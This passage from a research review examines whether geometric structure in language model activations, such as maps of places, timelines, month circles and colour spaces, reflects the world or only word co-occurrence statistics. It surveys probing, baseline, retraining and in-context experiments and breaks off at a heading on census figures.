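Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations could also achieve. This is correct for R², but nearly all of the variance lies between countries, so the result could hardly have been different. Measured by correlation, however, Llama-2's advantage within countries is not small.

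In a further test, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe had missed this finer information because its weights were fitted to separate countries, which reduces squared error most. After Barenholtz also removed what the activations shared with the static word vectors, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations thus contain a good deal of information about location within countries that a linear formula does not predict from word averages.

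### Leaving out whole countries, continents and periods

A probe can succeed by recognising the country, so Gurnee and Tegmark repeated their test, each time leaving one country out of the data used to fit the probe.

The predictions were scored by proximity error. For Lyon, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out, which is still far better than chance. Leaving out a whole century barely changed the error for historical figures (0.115 against 0.119). For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance.

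The probes usually placed a country left out of training in the right direction from the centre of the data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe converts to latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional labels could produce the same result. A probe trained without French examples can still use the resemblance between French places and Belgian or Swiss ones, just as it can place a missing century between its neighbours.

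Barenholtz removed more of this help by leaving out one of five continents, or one of five long periods, at a time:

| R² | GloVe | Word2vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, random split (latitude / longitude) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Places, continent left out | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.40 / −0.94 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.22 / −0.64 |
| Year of death, random split | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
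| Year of death, period left out | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

For places on a missing continent, every representation did worse than guessing the mean. Entity vectors scored −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. When the Americas were missing, Llama-2's median longitude error was 152 degrees, enough to move Chicago east to about the longitude of Kandahar.

A network with a perfect globe could fail in the same way, so this failure does not show that Llama-2 lacks a map. Suppose a network stores each place on the equator as (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is its longitude, and we fit a linear probe for longitude on places from 0° to 180° east. The best fit is 90° minus a multiple of cos θ, and its R² on those places is 0.986. For a place at 90° west, cos θ is 0, so the probe predicts 90° east, on the opposite side of the Earth. A better test would have the probe predict three-dimensional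 coordinates on a globe, which don't jump as longitude does.

Years do not wrap around, so the results for missing periods are easier to interpret. Here the language models did better than the static embeddings, including the entity vectors, which scored −0.27. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe. This is modest evidence that the language models' activations follow a timeline more consistently from one period to the next. Still, an R² of 0.19 is far below the 0.78 from the random split.

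### Pain and emotion without the words

Researchers often try to rule out word associations by keeping the obvious words out of their test sentences. Barenholtz examined two cases from 2026 in which this precaution was not enough.

Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion or use a synonym. One story for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. It leaves out the word "desperate" but includes many words that often appear near it. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication set written under the same instructions. Averages of static word vectors identified the correct emotion from twelve options 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

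The same held for ordinary writing. Barenholtz tested the vectors on Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, using AUC, the chance that a comment with a given emotion ranks above one without it. The average AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered it by only about 0.01.

The other case is a "pain axis" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in 25 open models. Static vectors separated painful situations from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, against 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models and 0.73 for a keyword search. But the static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, while all 25 language models separated the two. The comparison with positive experiences is therefore better evidence about the language models than the comparison with matched controls.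 Both research groups also steered their models, and comparing decoding scores does not bear on those results.

### What the baseline can exclude

If static embeddings match a language model's R², that score alone cannot show that the model has anything beyond word associations. The model may still contain a map, because two systems can reach the same R² in different ways.

The comparison with entity vectors also favours static embeddings in two ways. Llama-2 receives only a name, such as "Georgia", that can refer to more than one place, while each entity vector is already tied to a specific one. The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of most of the places. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof of what fixed associations can achieve once the entity is known, rather than as a fair comparison with Llama-2. Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures,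 and these items are easier for every representation. Llama-2's R² was about 0.70 on test places without an entity vector and 0.89 or 0.90 on the others.

Word averages, by contrast, understate what word associations can do, because they ignore word order and mix the senses of ambiguous names. The amount of training text also differs. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Llama-2 beat Pythia because it trained on two trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Some of the language model's advantage over static embeddings could likewise come from more text rather than a different way of learning.

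The geometry can still reflect the world when static embeddings score well, because word associations themselves reflect climate, language and history. The baseline distinguishes simple uses of text from more complex ones, but it cannot show whether the geometry reflects the training text or the world.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a stricter standard in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They say a network has *learned* a world model only if no equally simple formula could extract that model directly from the network's input. They cite Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as a case where more work is needed, since co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear map.

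During a test, Llama-2 receives only a name, but the spelling of a name can indicate where a place is, as "-ville" and "-grad" do. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured this by predicting coordinates from short letter sequences alone. These predictions reached half to two-thirds of the R² that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for world and US places. The Llama-2 probes still closed 63% to 77% of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score, so the activations add geographic information beyond what the baseline gets from spelling.

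For New York City, the language models may add nothing to what spelling provides. Spelling alone reached an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.22 for Llama-2-7B and 0.36 for Llama-2-70B, and Llama-2-70B's lead over spelling is within the margin of error. These scores are not yet evidence of the detailed city maps that Gurnee and Tegmark had hoped sufficiently large models would form.

A language model that beats the spelling baseline has learned geographic information from training that is not in the name, and one that also beats static embeddings has learned information beyond what fixed word vectors capture. On places worldwide, Llama-2-7B beats both, but if the static vectors are entity vectors, its margin over them is smaller than its margin over spelling.

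### Other and newer models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran Gurnee and Tegmark's world test on about ten other model families. Even tiny models produced a recognisable map, and R² rose steadily with model size. Larger models were more accurate on every continent, but their errors were less evenly distributed among countries. Errors tended to be smaller for countries whose names appear more often in the training text, while a place's population made no difference. Both patterns suggest that the map is more accurate for places that people have written more about.

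The newest model in Barenholtz's comparison is Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and newer models may order places within countries better. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) used only the most popular of the populated places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, but the positions it recovered were still approximate.

Newer models show a similar gap between coarse and fine geography. *GPSBench* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of coordinates and asked what was there. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time and the right city 23.0%, while GPT-5.1 scored 81.1% and 12.9%. Some gap is inevitable because there are many more cities than countries. A model may also represent geography accurately but be unable to use that knowledge with numerical coordinates.

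In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings. They withheld some regions of each city during training, instead of only when fitting a probe. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions from their training data, but models that received each location as a vector that varies smoothly across the map did better in the withheld regions. The experiment shows what models can learn about space when they are given coordinates, not what they infer from ordinary text.

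### Running the comparison on a new claim

Suppose someone reports that a language model represents the body mass of animals, because a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.85. A researcher could check the claim as follows:

1. Fix the list of animals, the layer, the prompt and the test items in advance. Predict the logarithm of mass, or the whales will dominate the score.
2. Fit the same kind of probe to several baselines and score them all on the same test animals. The baselines should include averaged static word vectors, letter sequences and, because "seal" and "crane" have other meanings, entity vectors.
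3. Divide the animals into obvious groups, such as insects, fish, birds and mammals. Calculate the R² from giving each animal the average of its group's training items. If this is already 0.80, most of the original score could come from recognising the group.
4. Subtract the group averages and measure how well each representation orders animals within groups. Then remove group membership from the vectors and fit the probes again, since the first probe may have missed finer information.
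5. Leave out one whole group at a time. Missing birds are a fairer test than missing insects, because other animals lie on both sides of them in mass and the probe does not have to extrapolate.
6. Report the language model's advantage in R², in typical error and in order within groups. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole groups, because animals of the same kind are not independent pieces of evidence.

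If the static embeddings do as well as the language model on every comparison, the probe gives no reason to think the model has learned more than word associations. If the model is better only at telling birds from mammals, richer word associations could still explain the difference. If it also orders mammals by mass much better than entity vectors do, the next step is to test the probe on animals whose names or usual descriptions are misleading, such as the elephant shrew, which usually weighs less than a rat.

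## Changing the training data and retraining

In ordinary text, word associations usually agree with the facts the text describes, so comparing trained models cannot show which of the two shaped the geometry of the embeddings. Researchers can find out by changing one property of the training data, retraining, and checking whether the geometry changes.

It is difficult to change only one property of the training data. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months, for example, also shortens the text, makes the names of months rarer and removes whatever else those sentences contained. Training a second network after deleting equally many sentences that mention a single month would show how much these side effects matter. The network's design, the number of training steps and the analysis should stay the same. The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training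 examples, also matters, because two runs on identical data with different seeds can produce different geometries. A change in the geometry is evidence about the data only if it is larger than the usual difference between seeds.

### Deleting the associations between months

Karkada and colleagues avoided most of the side effects by editing the co-occurrence table instead of the text. They took the table for the 25,000 most common words on Wikipedia, set the entry for every pair of months to zero (the value expected by chance), and calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the result. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings came close to the deleted associations. In the abstract they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the appendix shows that they changed only the table. They did not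 retrain a language model.

We can reproduce the effect with four season names and four helper words, "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". Suppose the table entry for two words is 0.4 if they belong to the same season, 0 if they belong to neighbouring seasons and −0.4 if they belong to opposite ones. The table's two largest eigenvalues are then both 1.6, and the season names lie on a circle of radius 0.63.

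If we now set all the entries among the season names to zero, the two largest eigenvalues fall to 1.29, and two negative ones of −0.49 appear. If we keep only the two largest components, the dot product of "winter" and "summer" is −0.18, compared with 0 in the edited table and −0.4 in the original. The four names are back on a circle, in order, with a radius of 0.42.

This happens because "winter" still co-occurs with "ski" and "summer" with "beach". A two-dimensional embedding has to place each season near its helper, which puts winter and summer on opposite sides, and two dimensions are too few to reproduce the zeros as well. Adding up all the eigenvectors, including those with negative eigenvalues, would reproduce the zeros exactly, so the recovery depends on using far fewer dimensions than words. More helpers make the recovery more complete. With 25 per season instead of one, the dot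 product of "winter" and "summer" returns to −0.37.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general case by treating the time of year as a latent variable, a hidden influence on many words at once. If the vocabulary contains N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal components and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N. The deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large N is. Standard theorems limit how far an eigenvector can turn when a table changes, and the limit shrinks as the gap to the other eigenvalues grows. For any fixed number of dimensions, the effect of the deletion therefore disappears as N grows.

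The researchers also tested which words the embeddings need to recover the calendar order. When they cut the table down to the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no data on pairs of months, the embeddings still recovered the order. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. Adding more words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than randomly chosen ones.

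The choice of seasonal words weakens this control a little. Karkada and colleagues picked them by how strongly each word's association with the months rises and falls once over the year, so the selection already used the calendar order. The experiment on the full vocabulary doesn't have this problem.

In a similar deletion experiment in 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as king and queen, and the embeddings still completed the analogies. Korchinski and colleagues repeated this on the Wikipedia table by deleting the entries for all the pairs in a family of analogies. Accuracy barely fell, even when they deleted the pairs of every family at once. Their model of binary attributes explains why. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in sex. Deleting the king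 and queen pair changes only one of the 256 entries in the row for "king", and the other 255 still determine the position of its embedding.

### What the survival of the circle shows

An account based on co-occurrence predicts that the circle of months will survive the deletion, which removed only the direct associations between months and left thousands of indirect ones. The proof that the circle survives relies only on word counts, so its survival does not show that the geometry comes from the world instead of the word statistics. The circle still reflects the seasons, but through words such as "ski" whose use varies with them.

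A harder test would remove seasonal patterns from the whole vocabulary. For example, a researcher could shuffle the names of the months separately in every article, but leave intact a set of sentences that state the months' order and mention every pair equally often. If the month embeddings of a language model trained on this text still formed a circle, word associations could not explain it.

### One world, seven kinds of data

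The opposite experiment keeps the world fixed and changes the information about it in the training data. Core Francisco Park (not the Park of the WordNet study) did this with 5,075 real cities in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). Each city has a random number as its name and a position on a flat map. A program uses the positions to produce statements such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", and a small six-layer transformer learns to predict them character by character. The coordinates themselves never appear in the data.

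For each of the seven tasks, the third column below lists the changes to the map that would leave every answer the same. This shows how much the task reveals about the layout.

| Task | What it asks | Changes it cannot detect | Shape of the city vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Moving, rotating or reflecting the map | Threads |
| Perimeter | The length around several cities | The same | A sheet |
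| Angle | The angle formed by three cities | The same, and resizing | A sheet |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Stretching one way and shrinking the other | Arcs |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads to another city | Moving or resizing | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of others | Any stretching or slanting | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether two line segments cross | Any stretching or slanting | None; the network failed to learn the task |

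In all six networks that learned their task, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² close to 1, so each network contained the map in the sense of the decoding claim. But the shapes of the representations differed greatly between tasks, and these differences remained visible across three random seeds.

The amount of information the data contains about the map does not explain the shapes either. Distances and perimeters determine the map to the same extent, but one task produced threads and the other a sheet. The distance task, one of the two most informative, produced the geometry least like the others. The shape presumably depends on which arrangement makes the answers easy to compute.

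Park compared the networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA subtracts the mean vector and tabulates the dot products between all pairs of cities. The score is the cosine between two networks' tables, so it runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations. Pairs of networks trained on different single tasks scored as low as 0.48. When Park trained each network on two tasks, every pair scored above 0.84, even if the two networks had no task in common. The average for pairs without a shared task levelled off near 0.85 with two or three tasks per network. A network trained on all seven tasks had a world map recognisable in its leading principal components without a probe.

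The layout of the cities is the best explanation for the agreement between networks with no task in common. These networks share the city coordinates, the city names and the network design. The design is unlikely to explain the agreement, because the single-task networks share it too. The names could matter, since a network might give c_1234 and c_1235 similar vectors because of their spelling. But the network that failed to learn the crossing task received the same names, and its similarity to the others was close to zero.

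The experiment also shows that a map can form without the kind of word association that produces the circle of months. The program draws the cities at random, so which names occur together carries no information about where the cities are. Simple statistics still give some information, because the compass answers for a city on the western edge of the map lean heavily towards one side, but counting which words occur together is not enough to turn millions of distances into a map.

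The training data strongly favored learning a map, because every answer these networks saw was correct and followed from the coordinates. Ordinary text rarely mentions distances, and some of those it mentions are wrong. The results show that a transformer can recover a layout from relations alone, but not how much a language model does so.

### Adding Atlantis

Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic, and fine-tuned (further trained) the network that had been trained on all seven tasks. The fine-tuning data combined 100,000 statements of one kind involving Atlantis with some of the network's earlier data. If the network used a single map for every task, learning Atlantis's location from one task should have helped with all the others.

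Fine-tuning on angles that involved Atlantis improved the network's performance on every kind of question about Atlantis. After fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only distance questions about Atlantis. Fine-tuning on distances together with another task gave worse results than fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone.

The vectors show the same failure. Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it did not, because the new cities lay off the surface formed by the old ones. When Park trained a network with Atlantis in the data from the start, the probe placed Atlantis's cities as accurately as any others, so their location was not the problem.

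The same facts about the world therefore produced different geometries depending on when the network learned them. This matters because companies often update language models by fine-tuning. A new place can end up outside the map that researchers find, even though the model answers some questions about it correctly. Park stresses that the link between distance and poor integration is a correlation with no known mechanism. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same problem, so lack of capacity is an unlikely cause.

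### Same data, different seeds

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 networks on a version of the city tasks, keeping the world and the data fixed and changing only the seed. Half of the examples also introduced invented places with explicit coordinates, but the coordinates of the real cities never appeared.

They then fine-tuned every network on a new task, computing the signed angle between two line segments. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities that defined the segments were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed the two groups, so a network could pass only if it represented both on the same map.

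The networks' losses at the end of the initial training were within 5% of one another, and after fine-tuning their median accuracy on unmixed questions was 0.89. But on mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, where guessing gives 0.06. Of the 278 networks, 216 scored no higher than 0.205, the level that Yang and Park treat as failure. In a random sample of 43 networks, each fine-tuned ten times, the seed of the initial training accounted for 74% of the variance, far more than the seed of the fine-tuning.

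To test whether the geometry was responsible, Yang and Park supplied it directly in a separate version of the experiment. They converted each city's true coordinates into a vector with a learned linear formula and added this vector to the network's activations throughout training. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but it stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. The shuffled coordinates identified each city just as consistently as the true ones, so the improvement came from the correct layout.

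This shows that a correct map is enough for the new task, but not that the networks' own maps work in the same way, because these networks relied on the coordinates they received and failed when the researchers removed them. In a second experiment, which is closer to the original question, Yang and Park trained two poor networks to imitate a good network's activations in the fifth of the six layers, and continued this during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good network's predictions instead had no such effect.

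Nobody yet knows which property of the good geometry matters. Yang and Park calculated several of the usual summaries of each network's geometry, including how well a linear formula recovers the coordinates within a region and from one region to the other. None had a correlation with later accuracy above 0.16 in absolute value. A map that is accurate when measured with a probe can therefore be of little use for a new task.

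The spread between seeds is also a baseline for judging data interventions. A researcher who trains one network on the original data and one on altered data could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the data. Language models also vary between seeds, though apparently less. Ten public versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their seed correctly answered between 30% and 54% of a set of two-step questions after the same fine-tuning.

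### Data that never relates two regions

Yang and Park also trained networks on data in which no statement involved both a city in the Americas and a city elsewhere. These networks formed two separate maps. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold of 0.205 on mixed questions.

The training data lacked only the statements that connect the two sides of the ocean, and the geometry split along the same line, even though Lisbon was still across the ocean from New York. This is the clearest case here of vectors following the data where the data omits part of the world.

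The network had little information about how to place the two groups on one map. If the data consisted only of distances within each group, we could slide or rotate the Americas across the map without contradicting any of it. Some of the actual tasks do restrict rotation, so Yang and Park say only that the data leaves the relative position of the two groups poorly determined, not that a joint map was impossible to learn.

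Supplying the missing statements later did not repair the split. After further training on mixed statements from all seven tasks, none of 25 runs passed the threshold. Training the network to imitate the activations of one trained on mixed data did work, and raised accuracy to 0.32. Together with the Atlantis results, this suggests that later data does not easily undo the influence of early training data on the geometry.

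### Geometry that forms within a prompt

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but a researcher can also change the data in a model's prompt. The weights then stay fixed, so a different random seed cannot account for any change in the geometry.

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving from each word to a neighbouring one, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B. As the list grew longer, the average activations for the words came to form the same grid. In another experiment, the prompt consisted of pairs of neighbouring words from a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as they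 were in the ring used to write the prompt.

The researchers measured the match using the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of all pairs of words linked in the graph, which falls as linked words move closer together. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word.

When Park, Lee and colleagues used a prompt to link the days of the week in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the normal order from the training data. A ring in the new order appeared in the third and fourth components. With enough examples, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new order.

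Park, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers the structure of the graph. They also considered a simpler explanation, that it copies a word's neighbours from earlier in the prompt. A model that copied perfectly would succeed on any word that had already appeared once, so its accuracy would equal the chance that a given word had appeared. On a ring of 50 words, that chance is 1 − (49/50)^l after l random draws, or 64% after 50 draws and 87% after 100. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly. This rules out perfect copying from the first example, but not copying that needs several examples.

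In March 2026 Andy Arditi proposed such a mechanism in a blog post. Language models contain attention heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. According to Arditi, these heads explain the sudden rise in accuracy, and the model does not need to represent the whole graph.

A grid or ring can appear without such knowledge. Suppose ten words on a ring start with random vectors, and the network does nothing but replace each vector with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This multiplies a wave that goes round the ring k times by (1 + 2cos(2πk/10))/3. The factor is 0.87 for the slowest wave (k = 1), 0.54 for the next (k = 2), and no more than about 0.33 in size for the rest. The slowest wave then accounts for about 65% of the variance, so the first two principal components show the ten words in order around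 a ring.

Karkada and colleagues similarly suggest that the model in effect computes co-occurrence statistics within the prompt. This would explain the distorted edges of Llama's grid, but Park, Lee and colleagues attribute the distortion to a random walk visiting the edges less often. A prompt that mentions every word equally often could help distinguish between these explanations.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying is only part of the answer. They alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, both using the same sixteen words. When the two were equally common, the activations showed both layouts, in separate sets of principal components. The researchers argue that copying local transitions would have produced one blended layout. But two unrelated arrangements of the same words have largely independent slow waves, so averaging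 over both kinds of neighbour could also separate the layouts. Their measure of fit for the ring doesn't support their argument either. The normalised energy, which is lower for a better match, rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with a long one.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also replaced the model's final activation on one graph with its activation on the other. Doing this in late layers made the model favour links from the second graph, including links that had never appeared in the prompt it was processing. They take this as evidence against simple copying. But the pasted activation came from a run on a different prompt, where those links could have appeared, so it may have carried the result of copying in that run. Both mechanisms may operate together, as they conclude, but local mixing and copying are so far enough to explain the evidence.

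Whatever produces the geometry, the model may be unable to use it for anything except continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) compared models that continued the walk immediately with models that first received an instruction and had to apply what they had learned several words later. The paper found that models struggle to use the representations they learn from the prompt. In some combinations of model and graph, the geometry also formed early in the prompt and then deteriorated as the walk went on.

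### Geometry that fades during training

The geometry can also change during training while the data stays the same. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the observation that most long passages of text occur only once, so a language model usually has a single example of what follows them. If every input has one correct answer and all answers are equally common, theory predicts that training will eventually give inputs with the same answer identical vectors and put different answers equally far apart. For example, "red circle" would be as far from "red square" as from "blue star".

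To see whether this happens, they built three artificial languages. The simplest has 800 inputs, each made of a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. For example, a number followed by "dark red" and "small circle" has the answer "red circle". There are eight answers, and nothing in them indicates when two share a colour.

After 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour or shape had closer vectors than inputs that shared neither, and in some networks the correlation with this pattern was close to 1. By 10,000 passes the pattern had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards equal spacing. Both the early structure and its later loss were stronger in larger networks. The two other languages, which had simple grammars, gave broadly similar results, though narrow networks kept more of the early structure in the most complex language.

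The early structure doesn't require a deep network. Zhao and colleagues found the same sequence in a model that only adds up word vectors and scales the sum to length 1. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first training step moves the vectors towards the pattern of shared attributes, while the best possible solution spaces them equally. As with word counts, the first step likely reflects shared answers. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same four answers, so training initially pushes their vectors in the same direction. Every complete input is unique, but its words recur in other inputs, and their co-occurrence with the answers is enough to produce the structure.

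It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which usually process most of their training text only once or a few times and so may never reach the later phase. Short passages also recur with different continuations, so training keeps favoring embeddings that place similar contexts close together.

In Park's networks, by contrast, the geometry of the cities settled within about the first 15% of training and hardly changed afterwards, while accuracy continued to rise. The task probably explains the difference. A distance or an angle depends on where the cities are, so the map remains useful, whereas a network that only has to tell eight answers apart eventually gains nothing from keeping the two red shapes close together. A researcher who examines only the final network could therefore miss a structure that was present earlier in training. Zhao and colleagues found that such structure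 can also remain visible in earlier layers after it has faded near the output.

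## Testing where text and the world disagree, and comparing models trained on different data

Because word associations and facts usually agree, the informative test items are those where what people habitually write differs from the facts. Ordinary text contains many such cases, so researchers can run this test on existing models.

Researchers can also compare networks trained on different kinds of data, such as sentences and photographs. If the two geometries agree, a quirk found only in text cannot explain the agreement.

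### What people leave out of text

People seldom write what their readers already know. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the resulting mismatch between the world and how text describes it. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appears fifteen times as often as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" are nearly 400 times as common as phrases such as "my spleen".

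Mentions of accidents are distorted in the same way. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often. That comes to about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash that year and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash.

Differences in overall frequency between the world and text do little harm to embeddings, because PMI corrects for them. Suppose 1% of scenes contain a banana, 10% contain something yellow, and 0.8% contain a yellow banana, which is 8 times as often as expected by chance. If writers mention half of all bananas and a fifth of all yellow things, independently of each other, "yellow" and "banana" still occur together in text 8 times as often as expected by chance.

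Omission becomes a problem when its rate differs between pairs of words. If writers mention the color of only one banana in fifty, but of a fifth of other yellow things, the ratio falls to about 0.86. "Banana" and "yellow" then occur together slightly less often than chance, and vectors fitted to these counts would place "banana" away from "yellow".

Text still conveys obvious facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A network could recover this information by drawing inferences from whole sentences, but it will miss much of it if it only tracks which words occur together.

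### The colour of a banana

In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) used colour to test whether language models inherit this bias. They asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They compared these ratings with phrase counts and with 14 language models' predictions for sentences such as "Most bananas are ...".

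Writers are more likely to name an object's colour when the reader could not guess it. In Google Books, a colour word precedes about 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts, but only 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. For objects with one typical colour, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings and 0.63 with the phrase counts.

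This partly supports the explanation from word statistics. For the same objects, the best version of RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) had a rank correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with 0.42 for the Google Books counts. A model that only reproduced the counts would probably not correlate with people's ratings more closely than the counts do.

Those predictions are outputs, so Paik and colleagues also tested the vectors. They trained a small network to predict colours from the vectors of up to 311 objects, then scored it on new objects. Its predictions had an average correlation with people's ratings of 0.54 for GPT-2 and 0.55 for RoBERTa, but 0.64 for CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. Training on images therefore added colour information that was missing from the text-only vectors, or at least harder to extract from them.

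These models are all small by later standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) asked GPT-3 and PaLM similar questions, and their answers matched people's judgements of typical colours much more closely than the smaller models' answers had. Training frequency still has some influence on newer models. In four Llama and Qwen3 models, *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that an increase of one standard deviation in the imbalance of training frequencies multiplied the odds of a biased answer about colour by 5.7 to 9.3. But the imbalance alone predicted biased answers only weakly, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

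The improvement with size counts against an explanation based only on neighbouring words. Text alone could still produce it, because a large corpus includes explicit statements, such as a gardening guide's explanation that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The larger models seem to be influenced more by such statements than by how often "green banana" appears.

### How much of colour space text contains

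Colours have a geometry, with orange lying between red and yellow. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested how much of this geometry language models can learn from text alone. Their reference was CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people.

They located each of 18 common colour words in CIELAB by averaging the colour samples to which 51 English speakers had given that name. For the language models, they averaged each word's activations over template sentences that applied every colour to the same objects. They compared the distances between colours in CIELAB with those in the models using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation.

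BERT's best layer reached a correlation of 0.24 with the perceptual layout of colours, compared with 0.23 for static fastText vectors and 0.17 for PMI counts within three words. The correlations were no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. Text therefore contains only part of this layout. Abdou and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes it markedly better than simple statistics do, but by this measure its lead over fastText is negligible.

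They also fitted linear probes, whose results look far better but are much less informative. After they subtracted the score from shuffled data, the probes accounted for 70% to 78% of the variance in CIELAB coordinates. But a probe can score well from the colour name alone, just as it can place a city from its country. The vector for each of the 330 colour samples is an average of the vectors for the names people gave it, so samples that people call "green" would have nearly the same vector even if each name's vector were random.

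Shuffling the samples also destroys this shortcut, so it cannot reveal the problem. One result suggests the problem is real: when BERT received colour words without any sentence, the average correlation between its distances and CIELAB was only 0.01, but the probes still scored 0.73.

Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, as "white" does in "White House", matched the perceptual colour space CIELAB less well. Warm colours matched better than cool ones, and Abdou and colleagues connect this to evidence that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. In both cases the geometry departs from human vision in a way that follows how people use the words.

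More recent work finds a similar influence of language in models that process images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hues lie on a closed loop in these models, but that the hues English speakers call "green" are bunched together. The paper compares this loop with the hue circle used in computer graphics, which matches perception poorly, so CIELAB would be a better reference. The hue circle gives green a wide range of angles within which people see little difference, so some of the bunching could reflect how people see color rather than how they name it.

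Comparing languages could help separate the influence of the world from that of the training data. Russian has different everyday words for light and dark blue, but Russian and English speakers have the same kind of eyes. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares the distances between colours in models' representations with those in CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. It also checks whether the distances stay the same when the colours are described in another language.

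### Census figures and stereotypes

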